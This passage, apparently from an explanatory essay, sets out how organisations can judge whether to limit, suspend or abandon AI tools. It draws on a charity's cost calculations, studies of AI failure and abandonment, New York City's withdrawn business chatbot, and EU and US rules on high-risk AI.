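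Some people will refuse to put a price on such harm. The charity can instead calculate how much the tool saves for each extra error. At 60p saved per message and two extra errors in 10,000 messages, the tool saves £3,000 of staff time for each additional person in danger whom it misses. Trustees can decide whether they would accept that trade-off without agreeing on what a life is worth.

A harder problem is that the charity wouldn't know the error rate. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3 in 10,000, it would need to check about 10,000 messages and find no such errors. Few small organisations can run that test, so they should avoid letting a tool make the final decision where one mistake could be fatal.

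### When a limit is better than withdrawal

The charity may not have to give up the drafting tool entirely. Suppose a third of the emails ask only about opening times or which documents to bring. Staff need six minutes to write such a reply, but only two to check a draft against a single page of information. After allowing for a minute's preparation and the 10p fee, the tool saves 80p a reply. Whoever opens an email can see which kind it is, so the charity can keep using the tool for these emails only.

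Restricting a tool works only if a person or a simple program can recognise the excluded cases before the tool acts. The remaining uses must also justify the cost of testing and maintaining the tool. If the errors are unpredictable, no restriction will separate the safe cases from the dangerous ones, and it is better to withdraw the tool. Blocking a use in the software is more reliable than posting a notice that asks people to avoid it.

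If a tool may already be harming people, the office should suspend it before looking for the cause. Suspending it is much easier if staff can still use the old procedure.

### Whether the tool works at all

These calculations need measurements, and organisations often introduce tools without any. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that critics of AI often share the sellers' assumption that the products work. People debate whether a system is fair, explainable or open to misuse before establishing that it does its job. For example, audits of hiring software usually check whether it selects similar shares of different groups, but rarely mention whether anyone has validated its predictions. Selecting similar shares doesn't make the software useful if its scores are meaningless.

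"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" sorts 283 reported failures from 2012 to 2021 into four groups: impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after release, and false or exaggerated claims about a product's abilities. The impossible tasks include predicting from a photograph whether someone is a criminal. An office should abandon such a project immediately, because a better prompt or newer model can't create a connection between appearance and criminality that doesn't exist.

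A collection of failures can't show how common failure is, and most of these cases predate today's language models. Raji and colleagues also argued that a product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh against its harms and shouldn't be on the market. That is true of software meant to find criminals in photographs. But a language model usually does some of a job well and some of it badly, so its owner still has to weigh the benefits of using it against the harms.

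### Why organisations stop

*To Build or Not to Build* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) studies why organisations give up on AI systems. It defines non-development as a decision not to build a proposed system, and abandonment as a decision to stop building or using one at any stage. Neither decision is good or bad in itself, since an organisation may abandon a useful system.

From research, journalism and industry reports, they identified six groups of reasons:

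- ethical concerns, such as discrimination or loss of privacy
- feedback from users, employees, campaigners and other people affected
- problems in development, including poor data and poor performance
- changes within the organisation, such as new priorities or a lack of support from leaders
- limited resources, including money, time and expertise
- legal concerns

They then looked for these reasons in a public database of AI incidents that Raji and colleagues had also used. Of its 2,109 entries, 91 involved abandonment, and in 77 of those the system was already in use. They also surveyed 28 practitioners, who described 12 abandoned projects. A case can have several reasons. Some table entries are ranges because the paper's own counts differ slightly.

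| Reason | Incident cases (of 91) | Abandoned survey projects (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Opposition or other feedback | 45–48 | 5–6 |
| Law and regulation | 37–38 | 1–2 |
| Poor performance | 23 | 2 |
| Limited money, time or expertise | 4 | 6 |

Poor performance contributed to about a quarter of the publicly reported cases. It was about half as common as opposition and less common than legal concerns, but nearly six times as common as limited resources. However, the database records controversies, so it favours reasons that outsiders can see. An organisation's public explanation may also be incomplete. When Stanford University took its language model Alpaca offline in 2023, critics had complained of misinformation, but the university's spokesperson mentioned only the cost of running it.

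The survey is very small and relied on volunteers from professional networks. Only two of the 12 projects ended partly because the model performed too poorly. In six, the team had not defined success properly or could not run a proper evaluation, so it may have abandoned something that worked or spent months on something a short test would have ruled out.

The practitioners also described five projects that they thought their organisations should have abandoned but didn't. One was a tool for extracting details from leases. The respondent who described it had warned that the model might invent some details, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first". Most respondents knew of no formal process for deciding whether to go ahead.

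Neither source can show how many failing tools remain in use, because the database includes only reported failures and the survey is too small to estimate a rate.

### New York City's business chatbot

New York City took nearly two years to withdraw a chatbot after reporters showed that it gave illegal advice. *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (NYC Mayor's Office, October 2023) presented the chatbot as a pilot to help business owners deal with city government. The chatbot was part of MyCity, a larger project to put city services on one website.

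In March 2024, two newsrooms tested New York City's AI chatbot. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), it suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. It also could not correctly state the minimum wage.

*New York City's AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024) reported that April that the city had decided to keep the chatbot running. THE CITY (2024) found that the site now described it more prominently as "a beta product" and told users always to double-check its information. This notice left the checking to the public, and a business owner who has to read the official page anyway saves little effort by asking a chatbot first.

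A year later, the city extended the chatbot to other government services. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the chatbot still gave inconsistent answers. When auditors asked about disposing of business waste, it said it had no information and could only discuss city government topics. When they repeated the question, it gave a detailed answer. Changing "NYC" to "nyc" could also affect the response. The city had earlier appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would answer, but such a limit is of little use if the chatbot applies it inconsistently.

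The city and its auditors disagreed about how often the chatbot failed. The city claimed an accuracy of over 95%. The auditors divided by all the questions asked, not just those the city had counted, and got 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025. They also reported that 50 of the 70 people who rated answers that July and August gave negative ratings. The city instead divided the negative ratings by all responses and got about 2%. Neither rating figure is an error rate, because people who leave ratings aren't typical and people who don't may also be dissatisfied. Staff could have largely settled the dispute by checking a few hundred randomly chosen answers.

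The city rejected all seven of the auditors' recommendations, including a review of whether to continue, change or end the MyCity project. A new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, finally ended the chatbot while looking for savings. In January 2026, he called it "functionally unusable" and said it was costing around half a million dollars. A member of his transition team had seen the newsrooms' reports and suggested that cutting it could save money.

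The Markup confirmed on 4 February that the chatbot was gone, about 22 months after the first reports. The city now sends visitors to NYC.gov, its ordinary website. Official information had been online throughout, so the city could switch the chatbot off without waiting for a replacement.

Chappidi and Singh's survey includes a chatbot for people applying for public assistance, which the organisation abandoned at the deployment stage. The respondent cited low use during a pilot, misinformation, the risk of over-reliance and the lack of defined criteria for success.

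### Legal duties when a tool gets a new purpose

The EU's AI Act regulates many systems according to their intended use, but a general-purpose model has no fixed use. The Act imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Classification depends partly on a system's "intended purpose", which the Act defines as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions. The provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents count as evidence of that purpose.

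Under the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's advertising promotes them.

A customer can also take on a provider's duties. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. A company that bought a chat assistant for drafting emails and then used it to rank job applicants could therefore have to meet the requirements for providers of high-risk systems. The original provider must tell the company about known limitations and failure modes and give it technical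 access for testing, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. A company that ignores such a condition may have to meet all of a provider's duties without a right to that help.

According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, the Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to follow the instructions and monitor the results. If they have reason to think that a system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. These duties don't apply until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

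*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, requires US federal agencies to stop using some AI tools that fail to meet minimum practices. The rule covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies had 365 days to document the minimum practices, such as testing before use, monitoring and a way to appeal. If a use does not comply, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality".

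Agencies must also compare the expected benefit with that of their existing process, much as the charity does with its drafting tool. They must do a new assessment if the purpose changes significantly. Small pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements by giving reasons in writing. The memorandum covers only agencies' own use of AI and gives the public no rights. It replaced a similar one from the Biden administration, and *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both to the same decade of advocacy.

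The deadline for federal agencies to meet AI risk management requirements was 3 April 2026. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes how they responded. The Department of Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to an earlier stage, and reported on the required practices for 90 others. The Department of Energy reclassified two uses, including Microsoft's Copilot assistant, as not high-impact, which exempted them from those practices. Several departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update.

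The reclassification may have been correct, since an assistant that drafts emails needn't be the basis for any important decision. But an agency can comply with rules like this merely by changing a tool's label, so someone outside the project should check how staff actually use it.

### Pressure to continue and reasons for patience

People who have promised or paid for a tool find it hard to abandon. The Markup (2024) quoted a contractor who worked on New York's chatbot and recalled that the city's team always asked, "How do we get to yes?" That question can help a team solve problems, but someone also has to be responsible for saying no. After the first reports that the chatbot had given illegal advice, the mayor at the time promised that the city would fix it and have the best such system in the world.

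It is reasonable to hope that a tool will improve. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test on which people could solve every environment. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. A judgement about what models can't do may therefore be out of date within a year.

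But an office doesn't have to keep using a failing tool while it waits for a better one. If the charity stops using the drafting tool for housing advice, it can still try a new model later, and it loses nothing in the meantime because the tool currently saves nothing. In New York, residents kept getting unreliable answers while the city waited for improvements.

A new model also won't fix a failure caused by missing information, so the charity should wait to retest until its records improve.

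The office should therefore record why it rejected a tool, which version it tested, what would make it reconsider and when it will test again. Chappidi and Singh recommend writing down the conditions for returning to an abandoned system, because many such systems return. Some of their respondents would reconsider a project if they had "more time" or "better employee bandwidth". Those conditions concern the staff, and meeting them wouldn't show that the tool had improved.

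In its entry for the drafting tool, the charity could record that a full check took 11 minutes, that the next test is in three months, and that staff will resume using the tool if a check takes less than eight minutes. At eight minutes, the tool would save 80p a reply. The charity can run the test on 50 new emails that staff have to answer anyway, and fully check every draft. If nothing has improved, the test costs about £5 more than writing the replies by hand. Fifty emails are enough to time the checks, but too few to tell whether wrong advice would go out in 1% of replies or 3%, so staff should keep doing full checks until they have a larger sample.
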